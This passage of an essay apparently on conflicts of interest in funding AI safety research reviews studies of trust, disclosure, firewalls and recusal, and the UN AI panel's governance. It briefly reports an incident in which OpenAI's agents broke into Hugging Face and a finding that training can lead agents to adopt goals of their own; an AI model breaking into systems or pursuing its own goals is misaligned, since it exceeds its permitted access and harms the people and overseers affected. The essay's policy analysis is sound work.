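Experts also lost less trust in papers from their own field. When an author had taken $1 million from a trading company, financial economists' trust in a study of a trading strategy fell by 15%, against 36% for economists who study industries and competition. The latter were more lenient than financial economists towards a paper on mergers by an expert witness in a similar case. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers admit bias more readily in others than in close colleagues. Similarly, doctors consider drug companies' gifts less influential than patients do, according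 to research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Specialists may also be more trusting because they know which results are hard to distort. Either way, a panel of AI safety researchers would probably worry less about a colleague's company grant than the public would.

Barrios and colleagues argue that the distrust they measured is consistent with real bias. They pooled medical reviews and found that company-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant findings that benefit the sponsor. But that ratio can't be compared directly with the 28%, which measures belief rather than study results.

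An invented example shows how company funding can change the trust a favourable result deserves. Suppose half of new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Then 60% of independent trials are favourable, and a drug with a favourable result has a 75% chance of working. Now suppose company influence turns two-fifths of the unfavourable results into favourable ones. The favourable share rises from 60% to 76%, which is about the gap that the Cochrane review found in medicine. A drug with a favourable company-funded result then has only a 62% chance of working.

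In this example, a reader should trust a favourable company result about 18% less than an independent one. Its value as evidence falls by about half, because it raises the reader's confidence from the initial 50% by 12 points instead of 25. Barrios and colleagues also distinguish trust from value, and estimate that a conflict of interest reduces a paper's value to their respondents by 39%. Such figures are about right if bias explains the whole gap in medicine, but too large if much of the gap exists because companies test better drugs.

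Readers who discount all company-funded studies equally would still misjudge many of them. In the medical research that Barrios and colleagues pooled, company-sponsored observational studies had 22.4 times the odds of a significant result that other observational studies had. Researchers don't assign the treatments in such studies. The difference was much smaller among randomized trials, so an equal discount would be too harsh on the trials and too lenient on the observational studies.

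### Adding a respectable partner

Co-funding might restore trust if people believed that a public partner would keep the company honest. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested a similar idea in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*. They told Americans about a planned study of the health risks of trans fats and varied who would carry it out. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit. Each of the 526 participants read about one of the 15 possible combinations and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the partners would conduct the research. A second experiment, with 627 people, concerned genetically modified grain, with the Food and Drug Administration as the government partner.

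Including Kellogg's as a partner lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Besley and colleagues reported the average effect of each of the other partners across all combinations, including those without a company. The relevant comparison for co-funding is between partnerships that all include Kellogg's and differ only in whether one other partner takes part. The averages below come from the published group means.

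| Partner added alongside Kellogg's | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| University | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Government agency | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Non-profit | +0.39 | +0.40 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly a third of a point. The non-profit appears to have restored around half of the trust lost through Kellogg's involvement, and the government agency little or none. This is discouraging for programmes that rely on a government's name to reassure the public. However, the participants were judging partners who would do the research, and might feel differently about a government that only helped to pay for it.

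In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in their own words. Of the 120 who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. A few expected Kellogg's to manipulate the others, especially the government agency.

A follow-up by the same group, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested adding safeguards instead of partners. In the first of two experiments, 1,263 people read about a partnership with one safeguard or none. A promise to keep the funders at arm's length raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points, an independent advisory board by 0.28 and open data by 0.17, though the effect of open data was not statistically significant. A partnership between Kellogg's and Purdue scored about one point lower than one between Purdue and the non-profit, so no single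 safeguard made up half of the difference.

The second experiment, with 1,076 people, tested combinations of the safeguards. Having one safeguard improved ratings, but adding a second or third did not improve them further. The best-rated version of the partnership with Kellogg's scored 5.20, lower than the worst-rated version without Kellogg's, which scored 5.51. These experiments may understate what safeguards can do, because even participants who read about no specific safeguard were told that the partners were putting some procedure in place. Reading a sentence or two about an advisory board is also less persuasive than knowing that a board has publicly overruled a funder.

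### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure lets readers adjust for bias but does not change the study itself. Healio's *Industry-funded meta-analyses more likely to have favorable conclusions* (2023) covers meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It reports that 81% of the 21 whose authors had company funding reached favourable conclusions, compared with 48% of the 63 with no company funding. Many of these papers had disclosed their funding, so the gap persists where disclosure is common, though it might be wider without disclosure.

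Disclosure can also change how people with a conflict of interest behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Those paid for high guesses exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about this incentive. Cain and colleagues give two reasons. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and they may feel morally free to exploit a conflict they have disclosed.

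The listeners discounted the advice, but not enough. If an adviser adds $4 because of the disclosure and the listener takes off only $2 more, the listener ends up worse informed than without the disclosure.

Results from later experiments are mixed on how general this is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and *Keeping a Clean Reputation* presents more evidence of harmful effects. Researchers elsewhere have found that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the problem. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a conflict of interest because he is defending his own earlier finding, though respondents to the Barrios survey considered that kind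 of conflict the mildest.

In the coin experiment, an adviser picks one number for the jar and nobody checks the reasoning, whereas an AI safety evaluator has to describe a method that other experts can criticize. The two situations are most alike when an evaluation depends on judgement that outsiders can't inspect. An evaluator who has declared free computing from the company or an old job there might then feel that the conflict of interest has been dealt with and take less care over a close call. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

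### Surveys about AI safety tests

Polls on AI show a strong preference for outside testing. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 in which 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful models, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

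Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, most people surveyed in each of nine countries already wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. In the survey, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned, the share ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore.

Trust in governments varies more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 54% worldwide and 81% in Singapore. A government partner might therefore reassure people far more in Singapore than in the United States. Among Americans in Verasight's data, Republicans were the group most likely to trust the government over Anthropic on AI safety, by 38% to 9%.

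Companies do poorly in most of these polls, but not all. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, people were asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, an agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with only 23%, and a coalition of AI companies came second with 18%. Among people who use AI daily, 29% chose the coalition.

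All of these polls let respondents decide what "independent" means. Someone who wants independent experts to test AI may or may not consider a non-profit independent if it gets free computing from the company it tests, or a university team if it has a grant from a pooled fund. None of the surveys varied who paid for a test, and no published experiment appears to have measured how co-funding affects trust in AI safety research.

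A fairly simple experiment could test how disclosing company funding changes trust. Participants would read otherwise identical reports of a university's safety test of a new AI model, with the funder randomly listed as the developer, a government, both, or both plus a philanthropy. Half of the participants would read that the test found a dangerous ability and half that it did not, because people may believe a company-funded report that embarrasses the company and doubt one that clears it. Some versions would also state that the developer could approve the text before publication. Participants shouldn't know that the study is about funding.

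A new study would need far more people than Besley and colleagues had in their groups of 26 to 50. To have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference on a seven-point scale, researchers would need about 480 people per group. They could also use real reports on older models, choosing reports whose findings other teams have since tried to replicate. Comparing trust in each report with whether its findings held up would show whether readers distrust the reports that turned out to be wrong.

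### Bias without distrust, and distrust without bias

Research can be biased or sound, and people can trust or distrust it, which makes four combinations. Three of the examples below are invented, and the FrontierMath example is real. The evidence that OpenAI's later FrontierMath scores are sound is strong but not conclusive.

| | Readers distrust it | Readers trust it |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased** | A developer makes a few feeble attempts to misuse its own model and announces that the model is safe. | A university runs a safety test after the developer has persuaded it to leave out the most worrying ability. Readers notice only the university's name. |
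| **Sound** | OpenAI's later models score well on FrontierMath, including on problems the company had never seen, but its earlier exclusive access leaves people suspicious. | A non-profit shows that a released model gives dangerous instructions, and several other teams get the same result. |

The most dangerous case is a biased test that people trust, because a developer or regulator may act on it. When people distrust a sound test, they lose useful information, and the company that paid for careful work gets little credit. If that happens often, companies have less reason to pay for such work. Distrust also hurts researchers without company ties. Only 2% of the economists in the Barrios survey thought that their profession disclosed its conflicts appropriately, so readers may not believe even an honest statement of "no conflicts".

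A safeguard that changes only what readers see can raise trust without reducing bias. An AI company could add a respected non-profit to a testing programme while still deciding which models the programme may test. Besley's results suggest that the public would consider the programme fairer, even though the company kept the most important power. A ban on fees can also raise trust without reducing bias if the evaluator still depends on the company for access.

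Other safeguards reduce bias without doing much for trust. An evaluator could hide each model's name from the people who grade its answers, so that they couldn't favour a funder's model even unconsciously, but few readers would notice a sentence about this in the methods section. A rule that every test must be published could even lower trust at first, because the public would see failures that companies had kept to themselves.

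## Firewalls, disclosure and recusal compared

A safeguard can reduce bias only if it removes some decision from the company's control or lets outsiders see how the company used that control. The table below lists who controlled the main decisions in the cases so far.

| Case | Who sets topics | Who picks projects | Who controls data or models | Who can delay publication | What is disclosed | Who can end the money |
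|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Companies and their lawyers | Scientific board for most grants, lawyers for special projects | Anyone could buy cigarettes | Unknown | Total spending, but not the lawyers' role | Companies |
| Company-funded drug trials | Company | Company | Varies | Company, under some contracts | Usually the funder, and now a registered plan | Company |
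| Health Effects Institute | Institute, after consulting sponsors | Institute's committee and board | Harvard and the American Cancer Society, in the reanalysis | Institute's reviewers, but not sponsors | All results and industry's total, but not each company's share | EPA or the companies |
| NSF and Amazon | NSF, with Amazon's part unknown | NSF | Unknown | Unknown | Total budget, but not Amazon's share of each award | Unknown |
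| Meta election study | Academics, within Meta's limits | Academics and Meta | Meta | Meta, on privacy or legal grounds | Funding and analysis plans, but at first not the emergency changes | Meta, for the experiments |
| FrontierMath (original problems) | OpenAI commissioned the test | Single project | OpenAI owned the problems | OpenAI could delay being named, but not Epoch's scores | Main terms, two months late, but not the price | Unknown |
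| AI Safety Fund | Fund's manager, with company advice | Unnamed reviewers | Companies | Unknown | Total and grantees, but not each donor's share | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with advisers | Institute staff, then panels, with funders allowed to score | Companies, for their own models | Depends on the grant | Total, grantees and OpenAI's payment, but not other companies' payments | Unknown |
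| METR at Anthropic | Unknown | Single assessment | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact, but its power to delay is unknown | Free computing, redactions and one evaluator's job talks | No fee, but Anthropic can end access |

The last column has the most gaps. Companies helped fund four of the AI cases, and for each of the four, outsiders don't know whether a company could have stopped paying partway through.

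### Firewalls

A firewall works best for decisions that a programme makes itself. The Health Effects Institute picks its studies, supervises them and publishes the results, so it can keep sponsors out of all three. NSF could likewise keep Amazon out of the choice of projects.

Topics are harder to protect from company influence, because somebody has to decide what a programme is for before any applications arrive. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government about the Alignment Project's advisers, one of whom sits on OpenAI's board. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the government answered that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This is a firewall around selection, but the advisers' stated job is to guide the programme's direction. Kahl points out that the first call for proposals came out on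 the day the government announced the board. The advisers could therefore have influenced that call only if the Institute had consulted them beforehand, and the public record does not show whether it did.

Programmes have good reason to ask companies about research topics, since developers know which problems they are struggling with. A programme could ask for this advice in writing and publish it. Outsiders could then compare a company's suggestions with the final call for proposals, although the company would still have influenced the call.

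A firewall also can't do much about access, because the company controls its data and models from outside the programme. The academics in Meta's election study had the final say on their text, but they could only write about experiments that Meta had agreed to run. Access terms can also bias a study directly. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, social media companies that share data typically require researchers to delete anything the companies have removed from their platforms. The companies cite privacy, but researchers studying harmful posts then lose many of the worst ones and underestimate the problem. If an AI developer imposed a similar rule on records of conversations with its models, researchers would lose the clearest cases of misuse.

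### Disclosure that outsiders can check

If Epoch had named OpenAI as FrontierMath's funder at the launch, readers would still not have known that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. To judge an arrangement like this, they need the terms of the contract, the dates, and the value of any support other than cash. An invented example of a useful disclosure might read:

*Company X paid the university $200,000 between March 2025 and February 2026 and provided free use of its models worth about $150,000. It could read the paper for 30 days before publication and ask for the removal of security details. It could end access to its models at two weeks' notice.*

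The dates let a journal check whether the grant falls within its disclosure period. A statement that covered only cash would have left out 43% of the support. The notice period shows how quickly the company could have punished the team for an unwelcome result.

Disclosures are rarely this specific. Princeton CITP compiled a list of the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. Some conferences gave only the sponsors' names, and others gave a level such as "Platinum", which at one conference meant anything from $16,000 to $31,999. A conference on human-computer interaction gave more detail about what companies got in return, showing sponsors that $50,000 bought 34 separate benefits.

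Even a detailed statement is of limited use if nobody can verify it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that journals have few formal ways to check disclosures, and that some authors acknowledged company funding while declaring no competing interests. They suggest that journals prompt authors several times, share a database of conflicts of interest, and be able to retract papers whose authors failed to disclose. Retraction seems too harsh if the paper is sound and its author forgot a small grant, since it would remove a correct result from the literature. A published correction would be enough. Companies could also publish every payment they make to researchers, with dates, so that anyone could check disclosures against them.

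Governments can be just as hard to check. In April 2025, British officials announced that they would pay £720,000 to Mila, an AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, under a contract nobody else could bid for. Mila was to employ staff for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The law required officials to assess conflicts of interest. A minister confirmed that they had, but Kahl reports that the government did not publish the assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which conflicts the officials considered or what they decided.

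### Recusal

A recusal rule has to specify which ties count, how recent they must be, and which decisions a person with such a tie must leave to others. The last of these is easy to get wrong. Suppose a panel of five can fund only one of two proposals, one to test company X's model for dangerous behaviour and the other to run the same test on a rival's model. Four members give both proposals 7 out of 10. The fifth, who recently had a grant from X, gives the test of X's model 4 and the test of the rival's model 10.

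| Rule for the fifth member | Average score, test of X's model | Average score, test of the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| No recusal | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Recusal from the test of X's model | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Recusal from both tests | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If the fifth member withdraws only from the proposal about X, half of the gap remains and the panel still funds the test of the rival, so the rule has to cover competitors as well. Even that can fail if the panel is also considering a theoretical project that tests nobody's model. The same member could give that project 10 while the others give it 7, and its average of 7.6 would beat both tests. When proposals compete for the same money, a member can hurt one by scoring another highly, so the only complete remedy is for the member to leave the whole round.

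The Alignment Project's record on recusal is incomplete, even though the UK AI Security Institute lists Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, among the project's backers. The question in the House of Lords also covered the advisers' declared interests and the recusal arrangements for the first round, but according to Kahl, the government did not answer that part. It did disclose that LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, had won up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads. Bengio is one of the advisers but had no part in choosing grants, so he did not need to recuse himself from that decision. He might have needed to do so earlier if the advisers discussed priorities that would help LawZero's application. Kahl notes that British guidance on grant competitions already warns against tailoring a scheme to particular applicants.

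Recusal becomes much harder in a small field. Suppose a proposal needs three reviewers who understand its subject, and the panel has four such people. If each has a 30% chance of a tie that requires recusal, there is a 65% chance that at least three can take part. That 30% is about the rate of recent ties among named reviewers of social media papers. If each person's chance of such a tie is instead 58%, the share of AI ethics professors in the Abdalla brothers' sample who had ever taken company money, the chance that at least three can take part falls to 20%.

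These figures come from neighbouring fields, and ties in AI safety may be more or less common, but they show how much a rule's effect depends on the period it covers. A lifetime rule might leave a panel without enough experts, while a rule limited to the past few years would let in someone who owes their early career to one company. The people who remain after recusals may also know less about the subject, since in social media research the most prolific authors were the most likely to have ties.

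A panel could keep some of that expertise by letting people with conflicts answer factual questions in writing without scoring anything. It could also seek out members with opposing views, as the Health Effects Institute did when it put known critics on the panel that oversaw its reanalysis. But the second approach works only if the field has critics who are independent of the companies, and a small field has few of them.

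### The United Nations' AI panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has all of these problems. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess research on AI and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its first short report on a single issue, published on 21 September 2026, covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

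Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to a company's investor is usually weaker than a tie to the company itself, and these ties don't show that the panel's findings were biased. The brief was also unflattering to OpenAI.

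Some members have more direct ties. The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the 40 is listed as working for OpenAI, but Microsoft has invested in it, and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. Under the stricter rule in the example above, members from those three companies would have had to stay out of the brief.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the founding rules of the UN's AI panel. It requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it contains no rule on recusal. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Companies may donate to the panel if the donations are public. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains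 that governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel has to write its own. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the policy on conflicts of interest.

The UN's *FAQ* attributes the panel's independence to the disclosure requirement and to members serving "in a personal capacity". It doesn't mention recusal either. Members serving in a personal capacity don't speak for their employers, but their employers still pay their salaries. Kahl reports that officials assessed candidates' interests before nomination and agreed on recusal where necessary. If so, the panel's safeguards are better than its published rules suggest, but outsiders still can't tell who has to withdraw from what.

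The panel's way of working could also weaken a recusal. According to the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly in June that members chose their own working groups and could read the drafts and attend the meetings of every other group. This openness helps 40 people write one report, but a member who stayed out of a group because of a conflict could still influence it unless the recusal also covered those meetings and drafts. Ressa said more broadly that the pull of an industry-funded field "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table".

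Two months before the Byline Times report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized the panel for naming its funders without giving amounts or conditions. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The panel had not published its members' declarations of interest either. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules. They say they found no evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

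The critics also have ties, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has received Omidyar money. The field is so small that a rule disqualifying everyone with any connection would also exclude some of the panel's better-informed critics.

The European Union chose exclusion for its own AI panel, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025). A similar rule at the UN would remove at least the four members whom Oweke counts as employees of large US technology companies, leaving at most 36. The panel would lose people who know how companies build AI. It would also lose members such as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic'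 rhetoric on risks* (2026). Her remark is not evidence of bias, since many scientists without company ties would agree with it, but readers will still notice that she works for an AI company.

Excluding company staff would not prevent every conflict of interest. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links to a state-owned bank, the UN reported. Members' own research can also create conflicts. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes the panel for treating the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure of the model instead of corporate oversight. This is somewhat unfair, since the panel did criticize the lack of basic security. But Bengio's LawZero is trying to build AI that doesn't pursue its own goals, and it could benefit if governments see such goals as the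 main danger, though he may equally have founded it because the danger is real.

Even a panel with none of these ties would have to use evidence from the companies. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that the panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems but had relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

### Stronger designs and their costs

Companies could not refuse to pay a compulsory levy, and it need not be large. A charge of 0.1% on Meta's 2024 research and development spending would have raised about $44 million, more than the whole Alignment Project. But a legislature would have to pass the levy, and politicians could then influence how the money was spent. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post raised this objection to public funding in general, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that peer review insulates NSF fairly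 well from politics. That may be true of individual grants, but peer review can't protect an agency's total budget, as the proposed cuts at EPA show. A levy would be safer if the law sent the money directly to an independent board. The law should also exempt small developers, for much the same reason that Desai wants audit standards they can afford.

Even without a levy, a company could give up its power to withdraw funding by paying five years of it in advance to a trustee, who would release the money each year unless the researchers committed misconduct or stopped working. The company could not then cut funding to punish a critical paper in the second year, although the researchers might become more cautious in the fifth, when they needed a new grant. The money could also end up tied to outdated questions, as it might have under a five-year plan written at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT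 was released.

Researchers can get some of the same protection more cheaply by using company money only for things they could do without. Dietterich wrote that the conferences he had worked with paid their core costs from registration fees and used company donations for extras such as student travel. A safety group could pay its permanent staff from public or philanthropic funds and spend company money on additional experiments. If the company withdrew its funding, the group would run fewer experiments, but nobody would lose a job over an unwelcome finding.

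None of this helps researchers who can't get into the system they want to study. A legal right of access would help if it specified what a developer must provide, such as particular model versions, safety test results and incident records. Researchers would also need protection from lawsuits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Elon Musk's X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the center used data collected without X's help to report a rise in hate speech. Finally, researchers would need a way to check that the data a developer provided were complete, such as having an auditor compare a sample with the company's own records.

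Access is hard to provide safely. Conversations with a chatbot can be very private, and a stolen model could help criminals or competitors. Secure facilities reduce these risks but slow research down. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose that companies release their internal research after a fixed period, or at least disclose which experiments they ran. They acknowledge that companies might respond by doing less research. This would be a serious loss in AI safety, where the developer is often the first who can spot a danger. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to run certain tests and release the results.

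A third party could assign the evaluator for tests of a company's models. Suppose five evaluators would find a certain fault with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. A company that knows this and wants a clean report will hire the last one, so the fault has a 50% chance of being found. If a public body picks one of the five at random, the chance rises to 70%. The evaluators also have less reason to be lenient, since the company can't reward them with more work. The public body would have to set the scope of the test too, or the company could negotiate a scope that excludes the fault.

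A random choice might assign a team that specializes in biological weapons to test for deception, so the public body would first have to narrow the pool to evaluators suited to the task. If only two groups can test for a certain danger, the company still has an even chance of getting the one it would have hired.
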